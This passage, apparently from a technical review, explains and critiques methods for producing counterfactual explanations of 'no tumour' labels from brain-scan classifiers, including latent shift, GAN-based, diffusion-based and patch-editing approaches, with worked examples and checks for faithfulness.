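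Chockler and Halpern address this by considering only scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and by requiring values of α and β very close to 1. If 400 of 1,000 such scans get the label "tumour", a single pixel has a β of only about 0.6 and fails. To pass, a set of pixels must include some from every likely tumour site, with values that rule out a tumour there.

They also suggest a simpler version for cases where doctors know how small a tumour can be. A net of pixels that cannot belong to a tumour is enough, as long as no tumour fits in the gaps. If the smallest tumour is a disc 10 pixels wide, the points of a square grid can be at most about 7 pixels apart, because the gaps are widest along the diagonal. At a spacing of 6 pixels, an area of 150 by 150 pixels needs 25 × 25 = 625 points, less than 3% of the area. Tumours usually look bright on a FLAIR slice, but some have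 a dark core, so a dark point does not prove that the tissue there is healthy.

ReX and similar tools build an explanation from a ranking of pixels, but a tumour can appear anywhere in the brain, so there is no obvious way to rank pixels when explaining its absence. In *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025) avoid this problem with a tool called nito. It computes a template in advance from the classifier and a dataset, which is the slow step, and then lays the template over each new scan. It doesn't need access to the classifier's internal values, so it also works with commercial products.

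The three researchers tried nito on several medical datasets and concluded that it was useful for classifiers of solid tumours, though they acknowledge that the implementation differs from the theory. One possible weakness is that the template comes from the classifier and the dataset, not the patient, so two people with quite different brains might get much the same explanation.

By 2026 Kelly and two colleagues had turned to counterfactual images. With two more co-authors, they wrote that masking-based explanations are less insightful for negative results, because masking is a way of locating a tumour and the classifier has not found one.

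*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) made an older proposal that is close to counterfactuals. It explains a label partly by "pertinent negatives", which are features that must be absent for the label to apply. A handwritten 1, for example, is a 1 partly because it lacks the bar across the top that would make it a 7. On a brain scan labelled "no tumour", the pertinent negative might be a bright mass in the left temporal lobe. Pertinent negatives are always additions to the image, whereas a counterfactual can also remove or darken something.

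### The definition and the formula

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell gave the standard definition in 2017, in an article about automated decisions and the GDPR. A counterfactual explanation states that a system returned its result because certain inputs had certain values, and would have returned a different result if those inputs had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. The other values should be as close as possible to the real ones. The EU's Court of Justice later suggested a very similar kind of statement for credit decisions. For a brain scan, the inputs are pixels, so the explanation can be a second, slightly altered scan.

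To find the altered input, Wachter and her co-authors minimise this quantity:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the original scan, written as a list of pixel values, and x′ is the altered scan that the procedure is looking for.
- f(x′) is the classifier's output for the altered scan, and y′ is the target output, for example a tumour score just above 0.5.
- (f(x′) − y′)² is the squared gap between output and target, which is zero when the altered scan reaches the target exactly.
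- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two scans, which grows as the alteration gets larger.
- λ is a weight that determines how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close to the original.

With a very small λ, the best x′ is almost identical to the original scan, and the label does not change. The procedure therefore finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target. Real scans require more complex methods, some of which use a second model to generate the images, but a classifier with two inputs is enough to show how the formula behaves.

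### A classifier with two inputs

An invented classifier uses only the average brightness L of a suspicious region and the average brightness E of an eye:

z = 0.10L + 0.05E − 8

In one patient's scan, L is 50 and E is 40, so z = 5 + 2 − 8 = −1. This gives a score of 0.27 and the label "no tumour". The label switches at the decision boundary, the line where z = 0, so z has to rise just above 0 for the label to become "tumour".

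Raising L by 10 reaches the boundary, and so does raising E by 20, because each unit of E adds half as much to z. The shortest path to the boundary raises L by 8 and E by 4, which adds 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 to z. Its length is √(8² + 4²), or about 8.9, compared with 10 for changing L alone.

Other ways of measuring distance give other answers:

| Measure of distance | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Distance |
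|---|---|---|
| Straight line | L + 8, E + 4 | 8.9 |
| Sum of the changes | L + 10 | 10 |
| Largest single change | L + 6.7, E + 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by the input's usual spread | E + 20 | 1 |

The last row assumes that L typically varies by 5 between patients and E by 20. Wachter and her co-authors favoured a measure of this kind, which gives less weight to changes in inputs that vary a lot. For the same scan and classifier, this measure leads to an explanation that mentions only the eye, while the plain sum leads to one that mentions only the suspicious region.

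The effect of λ is also easy to calculate if the developer uses z as the output, 0 as the target and the squared straight-line distance. With λ = 80, the best compromise is L + 4 and E + 2, which goes only halfway to the target and leaves z at −0.5. With λ = 8,000, it is about L + 7.9 and E + 4.0, which leaves z at about −0.01. The compromise always stops short of the target, so the developer should set the target slightly beyond the boundary.

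The classifier in the example has a fault. A bright eye raises the tumour score even though it is not a sign of a glioma. Such a fault is plausible, because the explanations that Blake and colleagues computed for a real network sometimes marked an eyeball. A developer who used the plain sum would see only "L + 10" and could miss the fault. She can look for it directly by forbidding changes to the suspicious region and rerunning the search. If brightening the eye alone still changes the label, the classifier depends on the eye.

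A radiologist would use the result differently. From "L + 10", she learns that the label would have been "tumour" if the region had been 20% brighter. She therefore knows where to look, which she could not have learned from the number 0.27 alone. If she can see a faint lesion there, she has a specific reason to doubt the negative result, because the classifier responded to that region but the lesion was too faint to change the label.

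On real scans, a distance can reflect how many pixels change, how much they change, or both. Kelly and colleagues used the straight-line distance, although a measure called LPIPS agrees better with people's judgement of how similar two images look. They avoided LPIPS because it relies on a neural network, and they did not want to explain one opaque model with another. They looked for counterfactuals for all 560 brain slices that the classifier had labelled negative in their test, including the wrongly labelled ones, because a doctor who asks for an explanation doesn't yet know whether the label is right.

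### Changes too small for a person to see

A change can satisfy the formula and still be useless to a doctor. A slice from the glioma collection enters the network as 196,608 numbers. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, and near one scan a one-unit change in a number moves z by 0.00001 on average. Changing every number by one unit, in whichever direction raises z, would add 196,608 × 0.00001, or about 2, to z. A z of −1 would become about +1 and the label would change to "tumour", although a person could not tell the two pictures apart.

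Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation, because an attacker could use it to fool a classifier. It counts as a very small change if distance is measured by the largest single change. Wachter and her co-authors pointed out that much the same techniques are used to find counterfactuals and adversarial perturbations. The formula alone cannot distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial perturbations, because it does not account for what a person can see and interpret unless the developer builds that into the distance.

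An adversarial perturbation still shows how the classifier behaves, and a developer should worry if changing each pixel by one grey level is enough to change a diagnosis. But it doesn't help the radiologist, who cannot compare it with anything she knows about tumours. Developers can make such perturbations less likely by limiting the search to changes within a small connected area, or to images that resemble real scans.

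The second restriction can be too strict. If the search accepts only convincing pictures of tumours, it cannot find a meaningless change that also produces the label "tumour". Kelly and colleagues think an audit of a classifier should uncover such changes, so they do not require their altered scans to be medically plausible. A visible but medically meaningless change, such as a brighter eye, is in some ways the most useful result, because a doctor can recognise at once that it should not have affected the label.

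### What the patient's brain would look like

An altered scan can show how the classifier responds to a change in the image. The claim that it shows how the patient would look with or without the disease is much stronger. For example, a large tumour can squeeze the brain's fluid-filled chambers. If a developer replaces only the tumour with healthy tissue, the picture does not show how this patient's brain would have looked without the tumour, because the chambers are still squeezed.

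The edit is still a good test of the classifier. The developer can extend it by restoring the chambers to their normal shape, to find out whether the classifier was responding to them.

The claim about the patient needs a causal model of the disease, which describes how a tumour produces swelling, displaced tissue and changes in brightness. The usual procedure, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps. The researcher first estimates from the scan what is particular to this patient and this scanner, such as the shape of the skull. She then removes the tumour in the model and calculates the scan that would result, including all the indirect effects of the removal. According to Kelly and colleagues, researchers have used this general type of causal model to alter characteristics such as a patient's race or sex in chest X-rays.

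Testing a counterfactual claim about the classifier doesn't require a model of the disease, because the label depends only on the pixels and the program. The developer can change any pixels, run the program and read the label. Nobody can test a counterfactual claim about the patient this way, since the same brain cannot both have a tumour and not have one at the same moment. A scan from before the illness or after surgery only approximates the comparison.

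Chockler and Halpern make a related simplification by treating pixels as independent, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. This is true of an image file, but a real tumour alters many pixels together. They accept that pixels may be causally connected, and note that no current approach to explanation seems to deal with this.

Suppose a network labels a patient's scan "no tumour", and the counterfactual adds a bright patch to the right temporal lobe. The patch is one change that would have altered the label. It is not a prediction that a tumour will grow there, and a real tumour in that location might look quite different.

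### Why one scan has many counterfactuals

In the two-input example, each point on the boundary line corresponds to a change that would bring the patient's scan to the point where the model's answer switches. Three such changes are L + 10, E + 20, and L + 5 with E + 10. A real slice has far more than two inputs, so the boundary is a surface with many dimensions, and a single counterfactual is one point near it.

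Choosing a distance measure narrows the possible counterfactuals but doesn't always leave just one. A bright patch in the left frontal lobe and a similar patch in the right temporal lobe might both change the label at almost the same distance. The search can also return different images from different starting points, because on a real network it can settle on a solution that is near the original scan but not the nearest.

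This variety is natural for negative results, since a tumour could have appeared in many places and one counterfactual usually deals with only one of them. A radiologist who is worried about a particular spot therefore needs to be able to choose it, as Kelly and colleagues' method allows. If she repeats the search for each suspicious spot, she gets something close to the explanation that Chockler and Halpern attribute to an expert, who goes through the likely sites and points out what would have to be different at each. She can also compare the results. A spot where a slight brightening would have changed the label deserves a closer look than one where only a large bright mass would have done so, though a classifier that misses a certain kind of tumour could mislead her here too.

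Wachter and her co-authors recommended giving people several different counterfactuals. A radiologist with a few minutes per scan will not study twenty altered images, so someone has to choose which ones she sees, and a provider could choose selectively. The provider of the invented classifier could show "L + 10" for every patient and never mention the eye, and each explanation would be correct. If the provider had to state its distance measure and search rules in the instructions for use, a hospital could at least ask what happens when the search is allowed to change only the parts of the scan that should not matter.

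## Producing counterfactual brain images

Most methods for producing counterfactual images use a generator, a second model trained to produce images, to avoid adversarial perturbations. But the generator can influence the explanation. If the altered scan shows a mass with a bright rim, the rim may affect the classifier's output, or the generator may have learned that masses usually have rims. Kelly and colleagues avoid this problem by editing scans without a generator.

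### Latent shift

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, described one of the simplest methods, which they tested on chest X-rays. It needs a classifier f and an autoencoder. An autoencoder has two parts: an encoder E, which compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers called a code, and a decoder D, which rebuilds the image from the code. The developer trains the autoencoder separately, so the method also works with an existing classifier. It has four steps:

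1. Encode the scan x to get its code, z = E(x).
2. Decode z, run the classifier on the rebuilt scan, and calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score would change with each number in the code.
3. Move the code along the gradient: z_λ = z + λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z.
4. Decode z_λ to get the altered scan.

A positive λ raises the score and a negative λ lowers it. Suppose a code has only two numbers, the rebuilt scan has a tumour score of 0.30, and the gradient is (0.04, 0.01). With λ = 120, the two numbers rise by 4.8 and 1.2. If the score kept rising at the same rate, it would increase by 4.8 × 0.04 + 1.2 × 0.01 = 0.204, to just past 0.50. Most of the increase comes from the first number, so the most important change in the picture would be to whatever that number controls, such as the brightness of one region.

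On a real network the rate changes along the way, so the software has to try several values of λ. Cohen and colleagues joined the resulting images into short animations, in which the score ranged from 30% below its starting value to 5% above it. They found that a disease was easiest to see when the animation removed it. Explaining a "no tumour" result requires adding a tumour instead. A 5% rise in the score would rarely change the label, so a developer would have to move the code further until the label changed.

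An adversarial attack uses almost the same calculation, but takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. Changing the code instead limits the result to images that the decoder can produce. How well this works depends on the length of the code. Cohen and colleagues settled on a code of 4,608 numbers. Longer codes produced spotty changes that did not clearly alter the disease, and very short ones lost small features such as ribs. On a brain scan, a code that is too short could lose a small lesion.

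The rebuilt scan can also get a different score before anyone shifts the code. In tests on three classifiers, rebuilding an image lowered the score by an average of 0.12 when the disease was present and 0.04 when it was absent. A brain scan's score could therefore fall from 0.58 to 0.46, changing its label from "tumour" to "no tumour". A developer should report the rebuilt scan's score next to the original's, and discard the explanation if the labels differ.

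Cohen and colleagues also made heatmaps from the largest change at each pixel. They compared these with expert markings using intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels two areas share divided by the number they cover together. The IoU was 0.33 for an enlarged heart, against 0.35 for a plain gradient heatmap, and 0.02 for air around the lung, against 0.01. Their heatmaps did better than those from gradient methods on Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, changing faster as the researchers erased what the classifier had learned.

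### Translating scans with adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. Pairs of scans showing the same brain with and without a tumour hardly exist, so developers can rarely train a generator directly to convert one into the other. CycleGAN, a 2017 design, needs only a collection of scans from each class. It has a generator G that turns tumour scans into healthy-looking ones, a generator F that does the reverse, and a discriminator for each class.

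GANterfactual, which Silvan Mertes and colleagues introduced in 2022 for chest X-rays, adds the classifier to this design. Training minimises a loss with three main terms:

L = L_adversarial + λ × L_cycle + μ × L_classifier

The adversarial term makes the images look real. The generator is trained to lower ln(1 − D(G(x))), where D(G(x)) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a translated scan is real. This value is −0.11 when the estimate is 10% and −0.92 when it is 60%.

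The cycle term penalises differences between a scan and the result of translating it to the other class and back:

L_cycle = ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

Here x is a tumour scan, y is a healthy one, and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel differences. This term forces G to preserve the shape of the patient's skull and brain, because F cannot rebuild the original scan without that information. Otherwise, G could return the same convincing healthy brain for every patient.

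But F also has to put the tumour back after G has removed it, which it can do only if G leaves some trace of the tumour. In 2017, Casey Chu and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to convert aerial photographs into maps and found that it hid details of the photographs in the maps, in a pattern almost too faint to see. A similar pattern in a brain scan could change the classifier's label, and the radiologist would then attribute the change to the visible edit.

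The classifier term penalises the squared difference between the classifier's output on the translated scan and the target class, which ties the image to a particular classifier. *Learn-Explain-Reinforce* (Oh, Yoon and Suk, 2021) applied the same principle to whole-brain MRI scans for Alzheimer's disease. Its generator takes a scan and a target diagnosis and produces a map of changes to add to the scan. The diagnostic network checks whether the altered scan gets the target diagnosis, while a discriminator checks whether it looks real. A single generator covers normal ageing, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease, and a similar design could presumably cover several tumour grades.

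### A generator trained without the classifier

Some counterfactual generators leave out the classifier term. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) presented one called CX-GAN, a CycleGAN that also learns a change map, the difference between a tumour scan and its healthy version. Murtaza tested it on BraTS, a widely used collection of brain tumour scans with expert outlines, and compared the map with those outlines.

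| Method | IoU (%) | Dice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM | 30.8 | 45.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.7 | 60.3 |
| VA-GAN | 89.5 | 93.2 |
| CX-GAN | 91.4 | 94.0 |

Zia, Nisar and Murtaza (2023) had already reported identical figures for a method of the same name in *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*. The advantage over VA-GAN (2018) is also small. VA-GAN produces a change map too, but has no cycle term to keep the result close to the same patient's brain.

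Grad-CAM and CX-GAN mark different things, so CX-GAN's large advantage does not show that it explains a classifier better. Grad-CAM marks the areas that a particular classifier used, which may be only part of the tumour. CX-GAN learns how tumour scans differ from healthy ones, so its map does not depend on which classifier labelled the scan or whether the label was right. Zia and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted to mark the whole abnormality. That makes CX-GAN more of an outlining tool. To learn about a classifier, a developer would have to run that classifier on the healthy version of the scan and see whether the label changed.

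The evaluation leaves some doubts even about the outlining. Both papers describe outlining the tumour by thresholding the map at its highest value. Taken literally, this would usually leave only a pixel or so, which couldn't give an IoU of 91%. Zia and colleagues also compared the scans with their healthy versions after masking the tumour in both. The structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, was only 0.75, so CX-GAN had altered the rest of the brain too.

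### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. During training, the software mixes a scan x with random noise ε:

x_t = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

The value a is close to 1 at the first step and close to 0 at the last, when almost nothing of the scan remains. For example, if a is 0.25, a pixel with a rescaled brightness of 0.8 and noise of −0.4 becomes 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.87 × 0.4, or about 0.05. A network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. It can then turn pure noise into a new image by removing a little of the predicted noise at a time.

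To produce a counterfactual, the developer adds noise to the patient's scan only up to an intermediate step, then removes it while steering the image towards the other class. Adding too little noise leaves the image almost unchanged, so the label may not change either, while adding too much may produce a realistic scan that no longer matches the patient's brain.

One way to steer a diffusion model is to add the gradient of the classifier's score at every denoising step. This gradient may be unreliable because the classifier was not trained on noisy scans. The developer can train another classifier on noisy scans, but the images then reflect that classifier instead of the original. Estimating the clean scan at each step and running the original classifier on the estimate is usually better, although it takes more computing.

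Another way, classifier-free guidance, trains the diffusion model itself with the labels. At each step, the software predicts the noise once with the label "tumour" and once without a label, then exaggerates the difference:

ε_used = ε_none + w × (ε_tumour − ε_none)

A w above 1 pushes the image more strongly towards "tumour". In 2022, Pedro Sanchez and colleagues used this kind of guidance to produce healthy versions of brain tumour scans. Like CX-GAN, this guidance can change an image convincingly without using the classifier that someone wants to explain.

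### The diffusion autoencoder

Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024) combined a diffusion model with an encoder in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*. The encoder summarises each image in a code of 512 numbers, and a separate noise image holds the remaining detail. The diffusion model needs both to rebuild the original, which it learns to do from unlabelled images.

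Atad and colleagues then trained a simple linear classifier on the codes of labelled images. Its decision boundary is flat, so the distance from a code w to the boundary is easy to calculate:

distance = (n · w + b) / ‖n‖

Here, n is the list of the classifier's weights and b is a constant. To make a counterfactual, the software reflects the code to the same distance on the other side of the boundary, then rebuilds the image from the new code and the original noise image.

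Suppose a code has two numbers, w = (4, 2), with n = (3, 4) and b = −10. Its distance from the boundary is (12 + 8 − 10)/5 = 2. The software moves the code by 4 in the direction (−0.6, −0.8), to (1.6, −1.2), where the distance is −2. A move slightly longer than 2 would change the label, so reflection moves the code almost twice as far as necessary. This makes the change easier to see. For a code labelled "tumour" that is far from the boundary, the extra distance could be considerable.

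In one experiment, the researchers took a random slice of 64 by 64 pixels from each of 484 BraTS scans and tested whether classifiers could tell if it showed swelling around the tumour. Two linear classifiers had areas under the curve of 0.63 and 0.57, while DenseNet121, a standard CNN trained from scratch, had 0.49. Guessing gives 0.50, so none of the three learned the task well, and we can't learn much from their counterfactuals about how a competent classifier recognises swelling.

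The images still helped reveal this classifier's faults. In one example, the swelling only partly disappeared, and clinicians noticed that the brain changed size between the original and the counterfactual. Atad and colleagues suspect a bias related to slice position. The brain looks smaller in slices near the top of the head, so the classifier may have used size as a shortcut.

However, the method explains a classifier that Atad and colleagues built on their own codes, and a hospital's existing CNN doesn't have this flat boundary. A developer could train a linear classifier to imitate the CNN, but Rudin's objection to using a separate model as an explanation would then apply.

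### Confining the change to one region

Generators often reshape the whole brain when they alter a scan. Rossi, Lopez and Comminiello (2024), in *TACE*, tried to limit the change to the tumour. They adapted OCTET, a method for explaining driving software, which represents a scene as a set of blobs. Each blob has a position, size and style, and a generator turns the whole set into an image. TACE uses 20 blobs and works in four steps:

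1. An encoder proposes the blobs for a scan.
2. The software refines them until the rebuilt image resembles the scan and produces similar values inside the classifier.
3. It adjusts the blobs to change the classifier's label.
4. It finds the blob that changed most, and limits the edit to that blob and those overlapping it, so that the rest stays close to the original.

Rossi and colleagues trained a DenseNet121 to distinguish normal brains from brains with a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. The classifier was 88% accurate. They measured how often each method changed the classifier's label, and how much the altered images differed from the originals on LPIPS, where lower values mean greater similarity. StylEx is another GAN method, whose generator trains together with the classifier's output.

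| Method | Label changed | LPIPS | Time for 250 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| StylEx | 42.67% | 0.33 | 30.5 hours |
| OCTET | 94.66% | 0.26 | 2.5 hours |
| TACE | 84.49% | 0.13 | 2.5 hours |

The abstract reports a "98.02% increase for brain tumors" in success rates. This increase is relative to StylEx, whose rate was 42.67%. TACE's rate was 41.82 percentage points higher, which is about 98% of StylEx's rate. The figure does not mean that TACE succeeded on 98% of scans or that the classifier became more accurate. Measured against OCTET, there would be no increase, because TACE changed the label less often than OCTET did.

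TACE's real advantage over OCTET is that its images stay closer to the originals, but its success rate is about ten percentage points lower. The lower rate may be informative, because an edit confined to the chosen region might not change the label if the classifier relies partly on something outside that region, such as the overall contrast. The three methods' rates may also come from different sets of images, since those for StylEx and OCTET correspond to whole numbers out of 300, the number of test images in each class, but TACE's does not.

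The name "Tumor-Aware" also somewhat overstates what TACE does. TACE picks the blob that changed most without checking whether it covers a tumour, so if the blob covered an eye, TACE would confine the edit to the eye.

### Editing a scan without a generator

In a method published in September 2026, Kelly and colleagues build the altered scan from pixel values that have already led the same classifier to label a scan "tumour". The developer first runs ReX on every training scan that the classifier labels "tumour" and stores the pixels that explain the label. The stored pixels can form a sufficient explanation or a complete one, which is stricter.

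To explain a new scan labelled "no tumour", the software follows these steps:

1. Find the stored "tumour" scan nearest to the new one. Kelly and colleagues use the straight-line distance, L2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.
2. Take the brightness values of the pixels in that scan's explanation, remove duplicates and sort them.
3. Choose where to edit the new scan. The default is the median position of the explanation's pixels, but a clinician can pick another location.
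4. Place a small mask there, for example a rectangle. Only pixels under the mask may change.
5. Move each of those pixels one step towards the closest value in the sorted list, and run the classifier.
6. If the label is still "no tumour", move the pixels further along the list and try again, as long as the altered scan stays within a chosen distance of the original.
7. If no step works, start again with a larger mask.
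8. When the label changes to "tumour", stop and smooth the edges of the patch. If even the largest mask fails, return no image.

Suppose the sorted list is 120, 140 and 160, and a pixel under the mask has a brightness of 95. The software might raise it to 120, then to 140, changing the other pixels in the patch in the same way. If the tumour score rises from 0.31 to 0.44 and then to 0.56, the software stops at the second step. It checks only whether the label has changed, so it does not need the scores.

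The result is only approximately the smallest change, because the software tries the available brightness steps in a small patch before enlarging the patch. It may therefore return a small, very bright spot when a larger, fainter one would be closer to the original. The software also produces the same result every time, unlike a generator that starts from random noise.

The published procedure smooths the patch after the label has changed, then returns the image without running the classifier again. Smoothing alters pixels and could change the label back, so the procedure needs one more classifier run after smoothing, which a developer can easily add.

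In one published example, the classifier missed a tumour in the slice, and a small edit to the image is enough to change the label to "tumour". The method works only from "no tumour" to "tumour", because it needs stored explanations of the target class, and these are less informative for "no tumour". To explain a "tumour" label, a developer would still have to replace the suspected tumour in the image with healthy tissue.

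### Counting only changes that stay close

A method can always change a label by replacing the whole scan, so a plain success rate is misleading. Kelly and colleagues use distance-constrained success. A counterfactual x′ counts as successful only if the classifier gives it a different label from the original x and the distance between them is below a threshold t:

success(x, x′, t) = 1 if N(x) ≠ N(x′) and d(x, x′) < t, and 0 otherwise

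N is the classifier's label and d is the distance measure. Suppose a method alters five scans. Four change label, at distances of 0.05, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.30, and the fifth keeps its label. The success rate is 60% at a threshold of 0.2 and 80% at 0.4. A success rate therefore means little without its threshold, and the ranking of methods can change as the threshold rises. Kelly and colleagues set the upper limit at a distance that 99% of image pairs in the dataset do not exceed.

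They measured distance using L1 (the sum of absolute pixel differences), L2, 1 minus SSIM (so that identical images score 0), and LPIPS.

### The comparison on 560 brain slices

The brain test used the low-grade glioma collection and the ResNet-50 classifier from Legastelois and colleagues' study. Kelly and colleagues compared their method with GANterfactual and with MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion autoencoder. As a simpler comparison, they also pasted the nearest tumour scan's explanation into the new scan. All methods used the same training data.

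With complete explanations, the new method succeeded on 85% of the 560 slices at an LPIPS threshold of 0.25, and also on 85% at an SSIM distance of 0.2. At low thresholds, it outperformed the other methods, including the version with sufficient explanations. MoPaDi changed labels too, but its images were much further from the originals. GANterfactual changed the label on most slices, but none of its images came within even the maximum L1 or L2 distance, so its success rate on those measures was zero.

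GANterfactual's images were also unusually similar to one another. Kelly and colleagues think the model had learned to turn every scan into nearly the same image. MoPaDi's brain images were too varied, differing from one another more than the original slices did.

The advantage was less clear on 277 photographs of skin lesions. The new method with complete explanations again did best at low thresholds, with 67% success at an LPIPS of 0.48. At higher thresholds, GANterfactual, MoPaDi and simple pasting all had higher success rates, though often by replacing most of the picture.

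The comparison is good evidence that small, local edits can change this brain classifier's label, but weaker evidence against generators in general, because Kelly and colleagues trained both rival methods with default settings on scans from about 88 patients. GANterfactual's defaults come from work on chest X-rays, and MoPaDi's from microscope images of tissue. The near-identical brains look like a training failure that better settings might have prevented.

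The distance measures also favour local edits. Suppose a generator rebuilds a slice of 256 by 256 pixels and, apart from any deliberate edit, changes every pixel by two grey levels. The L2 distance is 2 × √65,536 = 512. Making a patch of 20 by 20 pixels 25 levels brighter gives an L2 distance of 25 × √400 = 500. The two distances are almost equal, although only the patch is plainly visible. The L1 distance for the rebuilding error is 13 times that for the patch. A fairer test would also measure how far each generated counterfactual is from the generator's rebuilt copy of the original scan.

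The method itself has other limits. It can use only the brightness values in its stored explanations, so it may fail if the training scans include few tumours of a certain kind or few scans from a certain scanner. The edits need not look like disease, and a bright rectangle with smoothed edges could satisfy every condition. The next section discusses whether that is a fault. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful. At the thresholds where the method succeeded on 85% of the 560 slices, about 84 slices had no successful counterfactual. A radiologist would need to know whether the label for such a slice is secure or the search just missed an edit that would have changed it.

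### Data, computing and access to the classifier

| Method | Data | Computing | Access to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent shift | Many unlabelled scans | Train one autoencoder; little work per scan | Gradients |
| GANterfactual | Unpaired scans of both classes | Train four networks together; little work per scan | Gradients during training |
| CX-GAN | Unpaired scans of both classes | Similar to GANterfactual | None; it does not use the classifier |
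| Diffusion with classifier guidance | Many scans | Long training; many steps per scan | Gradients at each step |
| Diffusion autoencoder | Many unlabelled scans and some labelled ones | Long training; about 350 steps per scan | Builds its own linear classifier |
| TACE | Scans of both classes | Train a generator and an encoder; about 36 seconds per scan | Gradients and internal values |
| Kelly and colleagues | Scans that the classifier labels "tumour" | Run ReX once per stored scan; repeated classifier runs per new scan | Labels only |

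Training a generator does not always require a large computer. Zia and colleagues used a desktop machine with one 12-gigabyte graphics card, and Atad and colleagues also used a single card, though they trained for 12 million steps. Rossi and colleagues needed about 105,000 steps for their brain image generator. Getting enough data is often harder. Cohen and colleagues could train their autoencoder on four large public collections of chest X-rays, but the glioma collection has only 110 patients.

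Kelly and colleagues' method needs preparation but no training. The glioma collection has 1,373 tumour slices, and explaining 80% of them, roughly 1,100, would take about two hours at the six seconds per image that ReX took on photographs. If the provider retrained the classifier, the developer would have to repeat this work, because the stored explanations would describe the old version. Generators that train with the classifier, such as GANterfactual's, would also need retraining, but latent shift could keep its autoencoder.

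Oh and colleagues' method handles whole-brain scans, but the other brain studies described here edited single slices. A classifier that processes one slice at a time can detect a mass added to slice 30 even if slices 29 and 31 are healthy. A radiologist who scrolls through the scan will see that the edit is unrealistic, because a sizeable mass would extend into neighbouring slices. Explaining a classifier that processes the whole scan would require edits that continue from slice to slice, and the methods would have to process far more data for each patient.

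The methods a hospital can use often depend on its access to the classifier. A provider has its classifier's gradients and could use any of these methods. A hospital that bought the product may see only the labels, which are enough for Kelly and colleagues' method if the hospital has its own tumour scans and the software accepts altered images. The other methods that search with the classifier need its gradients, so the hospital would have to ask the provider to run them or give it access to the gradients.

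## Testing whether a counterfactual image can be trusted

An altered scan can change the classifier's label and still mislead a radiologist about why the label changed. The change she notices may not be the one that affected the classifier, or it may reflect the image generator's biases. A developer can look for these faults with seven checks, starting with the easiest.

| Question | Measure | Fault it can reveal |
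|---|---|---|
| Does the label change? | Share of all attempted scans with a new label | The edit has too little effect on the classifier |
| Is the change small? | LPIPS or pixel distance from the original | The method replaced much of the scan |
| Does the change stay within a region that a radiologist can name? | Share of the change inside the region, and the label when only that region changes | Faint changes elsewhere affected the label |
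| Does it match the tumour outline, if one exists? | Dice coefficient | The edit lies away from the real tumour |
| Does a repeat run, or a slightly different scan, give the same change? | Overlap between the edited areas | The result depends on chance |
| Could a real brain look like this? | Neuroradiologists' ratings, and a realism score | Impossible anatomy |
| Does the image change if the classifier changes but the generator does not? | Similarity between the two edits | The edit comes from the generator |

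### Label changes and distance

Suppose a developer tries two invented methods, X and Y, on 100 scans labelled "no tumour".

| Method | New label | New label within the distance limit |
|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 40 |
| Y | 80 | 72 |

X changes the label on 15 more scans than Y, but Y is ahead by 32 scans on distance-constrained success, which counts only new labels within the distance limit. X went over the limit on 55 scans, perhaps by redrawing much of the brain, so Y is more useful to a radiologist who wants to know about a particular patient's scan.

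Neither count shows that the images are faithful, because an adversarial perturbation could score 100 on both. In an example from *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), three methods each turned a handwritten 9 into a 7. The classifier was very confident about all three results, but they looked quite different, so its label could not show which one best reflected how the classifier worked.

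Y could have a similar problem. Suppose it adds a bright mass to each of its 72 successful scans but also slightly changes the texture of the whole brain. The developer copies only the mass into each original scan and runs the classifier again. If the classifier labels just 20 of these scans "tumour", the mass alone was not enough in the other 52, although a radiologist would naturally have assumed it was.

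Another weakness of distance measures is that they often favour images that remain largely unchanged, according to *Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) describes the extreme case of a useless program that always returns the original image. The program scores perfectly on composition, which tests whether a method reproduces an image when it has nothing to change, and on reversibility, which tests whether undoing a change restores the original. It fails only on the third standard measure, effectiveness, which tests whether the intended change took place.

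The smallest change is also not always the clearest. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that it is better to change one feature decisively than many pixels faintly. They measure this with a sparsity score:

sparsity = 1 − (average of the other changes) / (largest change)

Suppose an edit changes the brightness of a lesion by 0.8, and the size of the fluid chambers and the overall contrast by 0.1 each, on comparable scales. The score is 1 − 0.1/0.8, or about 0.88. If all three changed by the same amount, the score would be 0.

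### Named regions and tumour outlines

A radiologist should name the region she expects to change before she sees the altered scan, because almost any patch is easy to name afterwards. The developer can then measure how much of the change falls inside that region. When Rossi and colleagues inspected images from rival methods, they found large changes outside the tumour. StylEx altered the brain's internal structure and orientation, and OCTET added new structures.

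The developer can also undo the change inside the region and keep the rest. If the label is still "tumour", the changes elsewhere were enough to produce it. The border of a copied or restored patch can affect the classifier, so the developer should blend the edges and try a few different borders. A widespread change does not necessarily mean the generator is flawed, because the classifier may respond to something like overall contrast.

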